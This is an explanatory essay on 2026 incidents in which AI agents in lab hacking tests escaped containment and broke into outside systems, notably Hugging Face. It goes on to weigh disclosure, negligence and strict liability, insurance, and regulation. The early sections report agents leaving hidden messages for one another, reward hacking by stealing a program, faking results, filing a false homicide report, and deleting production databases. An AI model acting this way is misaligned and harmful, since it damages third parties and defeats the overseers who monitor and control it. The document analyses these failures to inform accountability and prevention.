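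OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face said that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to such tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also got into four accounts on other companies' services. The agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own internal systems as well.

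OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Axios reported the alert of 27 June.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents during a training run |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages, and agents reaching the internet |
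| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents cause an outage, and OpenAI repairs the system and resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity in its own network |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

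Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI found the cause about eight days after the attack began, following an alert about its own credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

### Other incidents and slow disclosure

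Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's admission and found that its models had attacked three organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, so some of the intrusions may have gone unnoticed for about three months. Meta also said that a model had hacked real systems during testing. Lawyers suing OpenAI have listed further incidents involving its agents, including intrusions on Australian government websites and at the code-sharing site RubyGems.

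The public learned of some incidents long after they happened. In July one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, and Anthropic disclosed the incident only in the autumn, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). A federal task force has since told AI companies to report security incidents immediately.

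California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 times when it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 of them public by mid-November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do, has documented 44 incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder. METR's count also includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' wishes, so it can't be compared directly with California's.

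Publicity about an incident can drive away customers and give lawyers evidence, so a lab has reason to delay disclosing it. The delay harms the victim, which can't replace stolen passwords until it knows that someone has them.

### Why the labs left gaps

Isolating a test slows research. When OpenAI tightened its controls in July, it said it did so "at the cost of research velocity". A hypothetical example shows why a lab might delay such precautions. Suppose better isolation and monitoring cost $200,000 per test and reduce the chance of an escape from 5% to 1%. An escape costs the lab $1 million and a stranger $10 million. The precautions save the lab only $40,000 in expected losses, so they fail the adoption condition. But the lab should take them, because they save the lab and the stranger a combined $440,000 in expected losses, which is more than the precautions cost.

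Some of the missing protection would probably have taken little effort to add. OpenAI had a monitor that looks for signs of trouble in the reasoning that models write down before they act. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but no such monitor was running on these tests. OpenAI had deliberately switched off other safeguards because filters that make a model refuse to hack would have hidden how well it could hack. A monitor that only observes the model would not have had that effect.

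OpenAI's training may also have encouraged the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program but instead broke into the original, copied it and earned a high reward. Paying staff to hit a numerical target creates the same problem, because rewarding the right result also rewards those who cheat to get it. Checking how a model reached its answer takes more work than checking the answer.

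The test gave agents a reason to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The test's makers had not meant to include such tasks, but it is hard to establish that a weakness can't be exploited. A lab that wanted a difficult test therefore had to spend time finding and removing broken tasks or accept that some agents would keep trying to cheat.

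Responsibility was also divided inside OpenAI. One team saw the messages in late May, but different leaders ran the response to the July outage, and they did not know the board was significant. They fixed the faults they knew about and restarted the tests.

Hiring a contractor to run a test divides responsibility further. National Law Review warns that responsibility fragments when a developer, an evaluation company and a customer each control part of a system. If the contractor sets up the network and the lab supplies the model, each may assume that the other has checked whether the model can get out. The lab may know more about what the model can do, while only the contractor may know how the network is connected. A contract can assign the checking to one of them, but the owners of outside systems the model could reach have no say in that contract.

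### What the labs changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. It moved staff to security and safety work, and on 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It described the result as "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It now requires monitoring of its strongest models' reasoning in all training and tests where they can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

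Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced another pause in training its latest models, after incidents involving US government websites became public, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). It then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. These decisions put a lab at a greater disadvantage than a promise does, because delaying a model gives rivals time to catch up.

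OpenAI made the first changes before anybody had sued it over the attack, so lawsuits can't explain them. The company had its own reasons to act, since its agents had gained control of part of its research network, and it says it was also preparing for the capabilities of its next model, Astra. A group of states had written to OpenAI in August, and Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Damage to the company's reputation must also have mattered. These pressures arrived within a few weeks of one another, so nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

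A coming share sale gave Anthropic another reason to be careful. On 26 October it applied to list its shares, and the same day, news emerged that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had demanded testimony from its executives. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models. Infobae reports that the company also expects disproportionate government scrutiny to continue. These warnings give investors a reason to ask about incidents that harm only third parties.

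The changes appear to have helped, though less than OpenAI had promised. California alleges that on 20 September another agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, rather than eight days, but did not stop the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until people intervened. Most of the public evidence on whether the stricter controls were still in force in December 2026 comes from the companies themselves.

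### Investigators who need an invitation

Outsiders could check the controls if labs gave them access. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

OpenAI chose which period the investigators could examine, and it could remove unpublished information from their report. The investigators say they noted anything important that it removed. The investigation did not cover the earlier escapes during training or OpenAI's own response, both of which someone would need to examine to judge whether the company had been careless.

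The researchers also write that they worried a harsh report might discourage other AI labs from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions but not their main conclusions. An investigator who depends on invitations has a motive to be lenient, though a weaker one than commercial laboratories have to go easy on the vendors who pay them. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

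In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could notice warnings like those of May and June before an attack instead of reconstructing them afterwards. But if a lab can end the arrangement at any time, the evaluators face the same dilemma every day. A fixed term and a right to publish would make them more independent.

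### Lawsuits and inquiries

Hugging Face did not sue. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for long court cases against the largest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build better defences. OpenAI later tried to invest $100 million in Hugging Face, but the talks failed, according to Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA* (2026). The investment would have given OpenAI a stake in the company, so it would not have been compensation. In September the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

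If a well-known company with a clear grievance doesn't sue, smaller victims are even less likely to. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, instead sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access but is not seeking damages. LASST has not been hacked, so it must first show that it has the right to sue. It argues that the incident forced it to divert staff and money. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

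California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

Bonta wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the company and its foundation. The total depends on what counts as a violation:

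| If the court counts each ... | Number | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Message or file on the board | 70,000 | $350 million |

The first two sums would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size, and the third depends on very generous counting. The court order would probably matter more, because it could slow OpenAI's research for years.

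The FTC disclosed its inquiry on 30 September, a day after the leading labs signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. By early November it had announced no formal action against either company. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI in September.

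The FTC is also looking at METR. If outside investigators draw regulators' attention, labs and researchers may both become warier of such work. LASST has already used OpenAI's candour against it by quoting the company's own account of the test in its complaint. OpenAI might still have fared worse by staying silent, because Hugging Face had gone to the FBI and would probably have traced the attack eventually.

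In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $30 million per billion, which is enough to change the calculation in the example above. However, the EU's AI law exempts some research.

### Negligence and anti-hacking law

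American victims who want compensation would normally have to prove negligence. They must show that the lab owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss.

Judges sometimes use a rule that federal judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 to decide what care was reasonable. The rule requires a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. This is close to the adoption condition with everyone's loss counted. In the example, the precautions cost $200,000 and prevent $440,000 in expected losses, so a lab that skipped them would be negligent.

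A duty of care is hard to establish in these cases. Courts readily find one when carelessness injures someone or damages property, but often not when a stranger has lost only money. A hacked company's losses are mostly financial, such as lost business and the cost of investigation and repairs. A lawyer told CNBC around 1 October that no reported incident had yet led to a confirmed breach of outsiders' regulated data, so the damages might also be small.

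Causation is hard to prove because many people contribute to an intrusion. OpenAI's agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login credentials that users had left exposed online. OpenAI could argue that others were partly at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen such an attack. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable", and the warnings that OpenAI missed support his view. The next lab will find it harder to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable, because OpenAI has called this one a "warning shot".

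Anti-hacking laws fit these cases badly because legislators wrote them for people who break in on purpose. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue, but excludes claims over the negligent design of software. A victim would have to show that the lab intended the access. California's anti-hacking law also requires that the defendant acted knowingly. LASST alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But OpenAI's staff apparently didn't know about the attack until it was over, so the court may have to decide whether what an agent "knew" counts as its developer's knowledge.

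Since January 2026, a California law has stopped defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also rejected that argument, saying that logs showed the systems following instructions. If he is right, the dispute is about the people who wrote the instructions.

### Strict liability for advanced AI

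Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI should be subject to strict liability, which would avoid disputes over whether developers took reasonable care. American courts already apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with dynamite, which remain dangerous however careful people are. Porcaro puts advanced AI in the same category because its makers admit that their safeguards are imperfect. Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, which lends the argument some support.

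The invented example shows what the different rules would do to a lab's expected cost per test, if every victim entitled to compensation sued and won:

| Rule | Lab skips the precautions | Lab takes them |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $50,000 | $210,000 |
| Negligence | $550,000 | $210,000 |
| Strict liability | $550,000 | $310,000 |

Negligence and strict liability both make the precautions worthwhile for the lab. Under negligence, however, a careful lab pays nothing for the escapes that still happen, so it may run tests whose risks to strangers outweigh their value. Under strict liability, it pays for those escapes too. The figures of $550,000 and $310,000 are also the combined cost to the lab and the stranger, so a strictly liable lab takes the whole risk into account.

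Most victims won't win compensation, and some won't know who attacked them. In the example, a lab under the negligence rule skips the precautions if victims recover less than 32% of what it owes them. Under strict liability the threshold is 40%, because the lab has to pay even if it takes precautions. Strict liability can still work better if many more victims win because they don't have to prove carelessness.

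Porcaro would also let a victim recover the full loss from either the model's user or the company hosting it. If courts applied this to labs and their test contractors, a lab and its contractor could no longer leave a victim unpaid by blaming each other. They would have to divide the loss between themselves, so both would have a reason to agree beforehand on who checks the network.

Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for activities that threaten injury or property damage, whereas these incidents mostly involved data. A state legislature could extend strict liability to "advanced AI", but it would have to define that term, and a broad definition could cover harmless systems.

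Strict liability might also discourage useful tests. Suppose a test is worth $250,000 to the lab. The lab would run it under the negligence rule, where a careful lab expects to pay $210,000, but not under strict liability, where it expects to pay $310,000. If the public gains more than $60,000 from knowing how well the model can hack, cancelling the test is a mistake. A government could avoid this by paying for part of the test, and the lab would still have the same reason to be careful.

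Business leaders at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York in December 2026 disagreed about who should pay for attacks that use AI models. Steve Cahillane of the food company Kraft Heinz wanted AI developers to bear much more responsibility, but was unsure who should pay. Carol Tomé of the delivery company UPS said that accountability should match responsibility and that who should pay would depend on the situation. She said she would feel very responsible for any harm to UPS's own data.

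Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's infrastructure, compared the question to whether computer makers should be liable when someone uses their machines to cause harm. The comparison fits criminal misuse of a model better than it fits the incidents of 2026. In OpenAI's test, OpenAI both made and used the model, and it had chosen which safeguards to turn off.

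## Insurers that price, limit or refuse AI risk

A lab or deployer that fears lawsuits can pay an insurer to bear part of the loss. The insurer then has its own reason to prevent breaches, and may know more than its client about how to prevent them. But an insured client has less reason to be careful. Many insurers also find AI risk so hard to price that they limit their cover or refuse to sell it.

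### How insurers can influence their clients

An insurer can turn away a careless applicant, charge it more, or refuse to pay a client that drops the protections it promised. It can also test an applicant's systems before selling a policy. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for an insurers' association, describes an airport that Allianz declined to cover. Among other faults, the airport let staff log in remotely without a second proof of identity.

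*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes an encouraging precedent from American anaesthesia. When malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society began pooling confidential claims to learn what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Lower premiums can't explain the whole decline, since doctors had other reasons to protect patients and medicine was improving anyway.

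Insurance can pass on the incentives that liability creates, but it can't replace liability. An insurer saves money only by preventing losses it would have to pay for. If the law leaves third parties to bear the harm from a breach, neither the client nor its insurer gains by preventing that harm. Insurers' inspectors helped halve American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, but only after lawmakers had clarified who was liable and required employers to insure.

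### What cyber insurers changed

Many companies say they improved their security to get ordinary cyber insurance. In a 2024 survey by the security firm Sophos, 76% had invested more in their defences to apply. Delinea, another security firm, found that 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Both firms sell such products, and neither figure measures whether breaches became rarer.

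Pain and Romanosky also report a less favourable study by Dingchen Ning, who analysed policies that one of the largest brokers sold in the United States between 2019 and 2022. Applicants' own answers to a questionnaire predicted whether they got cover. Scores from companies that scan firms' systems from outside did not predict this, although they may predict claims better. A better score also didn't noticeably lower the premium. Insurers mostly limited their risk by capping how much they would pay, so a firm that improved its security had little prospect of a discount.

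Ning found no sign that firms became less careful once they had insurance. One possible reason is that they still bore much of the loss. Pain and Romanosky report that insurers pay close to 70% of the cost of an incident for small and medium-sized firms, while Trout and colleagues cite 28% of losses for insured businesses generally.

Insurers also reach few firms and lose influence when they compete for clients. Only about 10% of small and medium-sized firms worldwide have cyber insurance, according to the Geneva Association. *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026) reports that the number of policies in the United States rose by about 34% in 2025, but total premiums rose by only 11%. The average premium therefore fell by about 17%, though this may be partly because some of the new clients were smaller. When prices are falling, an insurer that demands better security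 may lose clients to one that doesn't.

### Which controls go with fewer claims

Insurers know which clients suffered breaches, so they can check which protections those clients had. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the broker matched clients' questionnaire answers with their claims. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reproduce some of the results. A higher number means a stronger link with fewer claims:

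| Protection | Strength of the link |
|---|---|
| Hardening (for example, switching off services nobody needs) | 5.58 |
| Strict control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of individual computers | 2.23 |
| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| A second proof of identity at login | 1.44 |

The last result is surprising because insurers often require a second proof of identity, which a Microsoft study found reduced the risk of an account takeover by 99%. A company may answer "yes" on the form even if it protects only some of its accounts. Across 18 studies, hardening and installing security updates quickly were most strongly linked to fewer incidents, and *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* concludes that how well a firm runs a protection matters more than whether it has one.

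These are correlations, and well-run firms probably differ from others in many ways. For instance, firms that required a second proof of identity were less likely to pay ransoms (69% against 81%), though this requirement doesn't help restore locked files. Woods and Seymour both work for Coalition, a cyber insurer, but their main finding supports routine maintenance over anything an insurer or security firm could sell.

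Insurers' forms may also leave out useful questions. *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) found that the forms gave too little attention to recognised good practice, particularly in incident response. In 2025 Marsh McLennan reported that organisations that regularly rehearse their response were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident.

### When a discount changes the decision

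Suppose a deployer's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing customers a $5 million loss, for which the deployer is liable. Restricting the agent would halve that chance and cost $30,000 a year, including lost performance. The restriction prevents $50,000 in expected losses a year, so it is worth having.

If an insurer covers the entire loss, the fair premium is $100,000 before the insurer's costs and profit. The deployer then gains from restricting the agent only if the premium falls by more than 30%, and the insurer could afford a discount of up to 50%. The anaesthetists' discount of 15–25% would not be enough.

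Now suppose the policy pays at most $500,000 for losses involving AI. The fair premium for that part is only $10,000, so even free cover would save the deployer less than the restriction costs. The result depends on whether the deployer could pay the remaining $4.5 million:

| | Full cover | $500,000 limit, deployer can pay the rest | $500,000 limit, deployer has only $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
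| Largest discount the insurer can afford | $50,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Fall in the deployer's uninsured expected loss | $0 | $45,000 | $10,000 |
| Most the deployer can gain | $50,000 | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| Is the $30,000 restriction worthwhile for it? | With a discount above $30,000 | Yes, even without a discount | No |

A low limit thus weakens the insurer's influence, but a deployer with enough money to cover the remaining loss has its own reason to be careful. The start-up in the last column doesn't, because it would go bankrupt and leave its customers with most of the loss. Pain and Romanosky similarly doubt that a $10,000 discount on a policy with a $100,000 limit would persuade a firm to spend $100,000 on security.

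Sometimes an insurer can't afford a discount large enough to pay for a security measure. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) puts the median loss from a data breach at $170,000 and the frequency of breaches at information firms at about 1.5%, which gives an expected loss of $2,550. A firewall that costs $2,960 and prevents 80% of this loss saves only $2,040. If the costs and losses are both annual, the firewall costs more than the insurer can afford to take off the premium. But the median doesn't reflect the size of a few enormous breaches, so the true saving may be much larger.

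### AI cover on sale in 2026

Insurers already cover many AI risks they have not priced. The broker Aon estimated that more than 90% of insured AI risk was "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. Silent cover creates moral hazard and gives insurers little chance to require the inspections or offer the discounts that might offset it.

Many insurers have tried to exclude AI from their cover. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that in late 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and agents. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American insurance policies released form CG 40 47. Adding this form to a general liability policy removes cover for injuries, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI,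 according to *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine.

The exclusion is optional. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article from October 2026, reports that AIG and Chubb were among the insurers that could use it. Verisk, the company behind the form, was considering further exclusions for AI agents. Marsh, the largest broker, objected that exclusions would cause more disputes and said it would advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposed them. Marsh acts for buyers, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad.

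Leading cyber insurers now expressly cover some losses that involve AI, such as payments made after a call in which AI imitates an executive. But the payouts can be small. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million programme that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. Insurers also usually design these policies for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, used valid credentials to delete the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds. A cyber policy might not cover such a loss because there was no attacker.

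Larger companies can buy more cover, though far less than they might need. A Munich Re spokesman said the company's cover for errors by AI models went up to $50 million. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits*, which relies on unnamed people quoted in the Financial Times. Anthropic settled a single copyright case with authors for $1.5 billion, five times that amount.

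George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said in October 2026 that cover in the billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His company benefits if buyers believe cover is scarce, but the figures from Munich Re and OpenAI are consistent with his claim. The head of Marsh's brokerage also said there was too little capacity for every kind of AI risk, though he thought this was changing.

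OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits instead of relying on insurance. A company that pays its own losses has more reason to prevent them than an insured company does, but no insurer checks its security.

### One fault, thousands of claims

An insurer with 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year, can expect about 100 claims. If the losses are independent, it will rarely have fewer than 80 or more than 120, and setting aside $130 million would almost always be enough.

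If all the clients use the same model and one fault affects them together, the expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer has no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in claims in the other. If investors want 5% a year for putting $10 billion at risk, each client has to pay $50,000 on top of its $10,000 expected loss, and many would rather go without insurance.

The real market resembles the second case. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. An Aon executive told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. Ordinary cyber insurance has a milder version of the problem. *The supply of cyber risk insurance* (Eling, Kartasheva and Ning, 2024) attributes the shortage of cover to rare but huge losses, uncertainty about how likely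 they are, and clients who know more about their risks than insurers do.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at the model's developer. This would make policies for deployers cheaper, but it would remove the insurer's reason to care about faults in the model. Deployers can rarely fix these faults, so a discount on their premiums would have little effect anyway. The developer would need to bear the losses through liability, its contracts or its own insurance.

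### A standard, a test and a policy

Past claims are a poor guide to AI losses, because models and their uses change within months. Specialist insurers therefore rely more on testing. One of them is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), co-founded by Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, with backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Trout and three co-authors, including Kvist, work there. Their report describes how the parts of such a business should fit together:

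1. A standard lists the protections a client needs, such as narrow permissions for its agents and records of what they do.
2. Auditors check these protections, and testers attack the client's agents to see how often they fail.
3. The insurer uses the results to accept or refuse the client and set the premium. It repeats the tests during the policy and can make payment depend on keeping up the protections.
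4. Investigators study each serious loss, and the findings go into the next version of the standard.

Insurers have tied coverage to safety testing before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment that might cause fires. Insurers came to use its mark to decide whether equipment was insurable, and lawmakers later wrote the mark into codes.

An insurer that approves an unsafe system pays when the system fails, whereas a laboratory certifying products under the Common Criteria does not. That gives the insurer a reason to test honestly, provided it bears a large share of the losses. If a firm wrote the standard, ran the tests and earned a commission while other insurers paid the claims, it would have a reason to approve weak applicants.

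A few hundred test attacks can't reliably show which of two highly resistant agents is safer, though a premium should reflect the difference. The tests can identify an agent that obeys 10% of injected instructions, which is probably enough for an insurer to decide whom to refuse.

Applicants for AI cover now face more scrutiny. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base these policies on simulated tests, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that renewals are turning into audits of how clients manage AI. But scrutiny doesn't necessarily improve security, and some insurers may be too easily satisfied. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five in another survey said it had a mature system for governing AI agents. The surveys covered different people, so they don't prove the underwriters wrong. Trout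 and colleagues say a success like the anaesthetists' is possible for AI, but they don't predict it.

### Directors' and officers' insurance

Companies also buy insurance that pays when someone sues their executives personally over their decisions. The intrusions by AI models during tests in 2026 led insurers to ask whether they might have to pay under such policies. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, summarised the Financial Times' reporting on the question in October. Tim Rayner of Verisk argued that OpenAI's chief executive was ultimately responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, because the company had lacked control. Others agreed that such claims were possible in principle, but said no court had tested them.

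Aaron Le Marquer, a lawyer who represents policyholders, said that to win a lawsuit, OpenAI's shareholders would have to prove that poor risk management had harmed the company. A breach that harmed only outsiders would give shareholders little to sue over. The threat of such a lawsuit makes executives protect shareholders, but it helps outsiders only when their losses also hurt the company.

Executives have less to fear from lawsuits when they have liability insurance, because the insurer pays. Some insurers have sought approval to exclude every claim involving AI from these policies. Executives might then have to pay such claims themselves, which would make them more careful but might also make them reject useful projects.

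David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested a more selective approach. The voluntary accord that leading labs signed in September 2026 lets staff report safety problems internally. Sacks argued that an insurer could in some circumstances use such a report to deny cover to executives. An executive who had received a report would then have a strong reason to fix the problem, but executives would also have a reason to discourage written reports. An insurer could avoid this by denying cover only to executives who ignored a report.

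### A government backstop

Private insurers can't cover the largest losses, so some in the industry want the US government to pay for those losses. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. They point to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which insurers withdrew terrorism cover and major building projects stopped until the government intervened. A government backstop would let insurers sell policies without risking bankruptcy.

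The objection is that it would restore moral hazard where the stakes are highest. Suppose a developer faces a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion catastrophe. It could halve the chance by spending $5 million a year, which would prevent $25 million in expected losses. The developer has $20 billion to lose and no private insurance:

| Arrangement | What the developer saves by halving the chance | Does it spend the $5 million? |
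|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $10 million | Yes |
| Free backstop for losses above $1 billion | $0.5 million | No |
| The same backstop, at a premium equal to the expected loss it covers | $25 million | Yes |

Without a backstop, the developer ignores the $30 billion it could never pay, but it could still lose the other $20 billion, which is enough to make it careful. A free backstop removes most of its incentive to be careful. If the government charges a premium that falls as security improves, the developer takes the entire $50 billion loss into account.

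To set that premium, the government would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Such estimates can differ widely. Insurers once put the chance of a serious nuclear accident at about one in 400 per reactor per year, while a government report put it at one in 20,000. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found the insurers' figure roughly right. The insurers had their own money at stake, which is a good reason to have insurers bear part of the loss under any backstop and to base the government's premium on theirs.

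After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators also formed a mutual, an insurer owned by its members. It backed a system in which operators inspected each other, and it gave discounts to those that did well. Trout and colleagues suggest something similar for frontier labs. Each lab would help pay for accidents at other labs, which would give it a reason to inspect those labs, but it would also have to show competitors how it works.

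## Laws that make security a duty

Insurers can pass on only the losses that the law makes their clients pay for. Lawmakers can increase those losses by making companies compensate victims. They can also require security before anything goes wrong, or make companies disclose security failures so that customers and investors can react.

These approaches depend on different people being well informed. A security requirement works only if regulators know which protections matter and can find out which companies lack them. Liability lets the company decide which protections matter, but it works only if victims can prove who harmed them and the company can pay. Disclosure requires little of the state, but it puts pressure on a company only if its customers can switch to a competitor. Studies of changes to liability or disclosure rules in other areas have found mixed results.

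### The 2015 shift in card-fraud liability

Criminals could copy the magnetic stripe of an American payment card onto a blank card and use the clone in a shop. A chip creates a new code for each purchase, so copied data won't produce a working chip card. But chips help only if the bank puts them on its cards and the shop has a terminal that can read them. Banks usually bore the loss from clones, so a shop gained little by buying a new terminal.

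In October 2015 Visa, Mastercard and other card networks changed who bore the loss when a criminal used a cloned card in a shop. The shop bore it if the clone was of a chip card and the shop's terminal could read only the stripe. The bank bore it if the shop had a chip terminal but the bank had not issued a chip card. The rules did not require anyone to buy new equipment, so a café that rarely saw a cloned card could sensibly keep its old terminal, while an electronics shop had a strong reason to replace it. The networks made this change by contract, without waiting for a law, and gave petrol stations until April 2021 because new pumps are expensive.

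By 2018, according to Visa, fraud with cloned cards had fallen by about three-quarters at shops that had switched. That figure leaves out criminals who took their clones elsewhere. A Federal Reserve study from 2018 covers the whole country:

| Card fraud in the United States | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Online and other remote purchases | $3.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
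| Total | $7.1 billion | $7.5 billion |

In-person fraud fell by about a fifth, but remote fraud rose by about a third, because a chip can't protect a purchase made by typing in the card number. Some of that rise would have happened anyway because online shopping was growing, but these national totals don't show how much. Online merchants already bore most losses from stolen card numbers, but they had no defence as cheap and reliable as the chip. Liability can lead people to adopt an existing defence, but it achieves less when nobody has found a complete one, as with prompt injection.

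### Breach-notification laws

Between 2003 and 2018, all fifty American states passed laws requiring organisations to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data, according to Kesari (2024). Legislators hoped that people would then protect themselves, for instance by blocking new credit in their name, and that companies would improve their security to avoid the embarrassment of disclosing a breach.

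States passed data breach disclosure laws at different times. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) therefore compared changes in identity theft between states that had just passed a law and states that had not. They used thefts that victims reported to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, and controlled for national trends, lasting differences between states, and other kinds of fraud. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%. In an earlier version, they estimated a reduction of 5.7%, with a margin of error from 1.7% to 9.8%. States with more identity theft had not passed their laws sooner, which makes the comparison less likely to be misleading.

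The paper describes this as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the data covered identity theft of every kind, including cases that began with stolen mail. If breaches caused at most 35% of cases, which is the paper's upper figure, and the laws affected only those cases, then breach-related theft must have fallen by at least 17%, a respectable result for a law that mainly requires companies to send notices.

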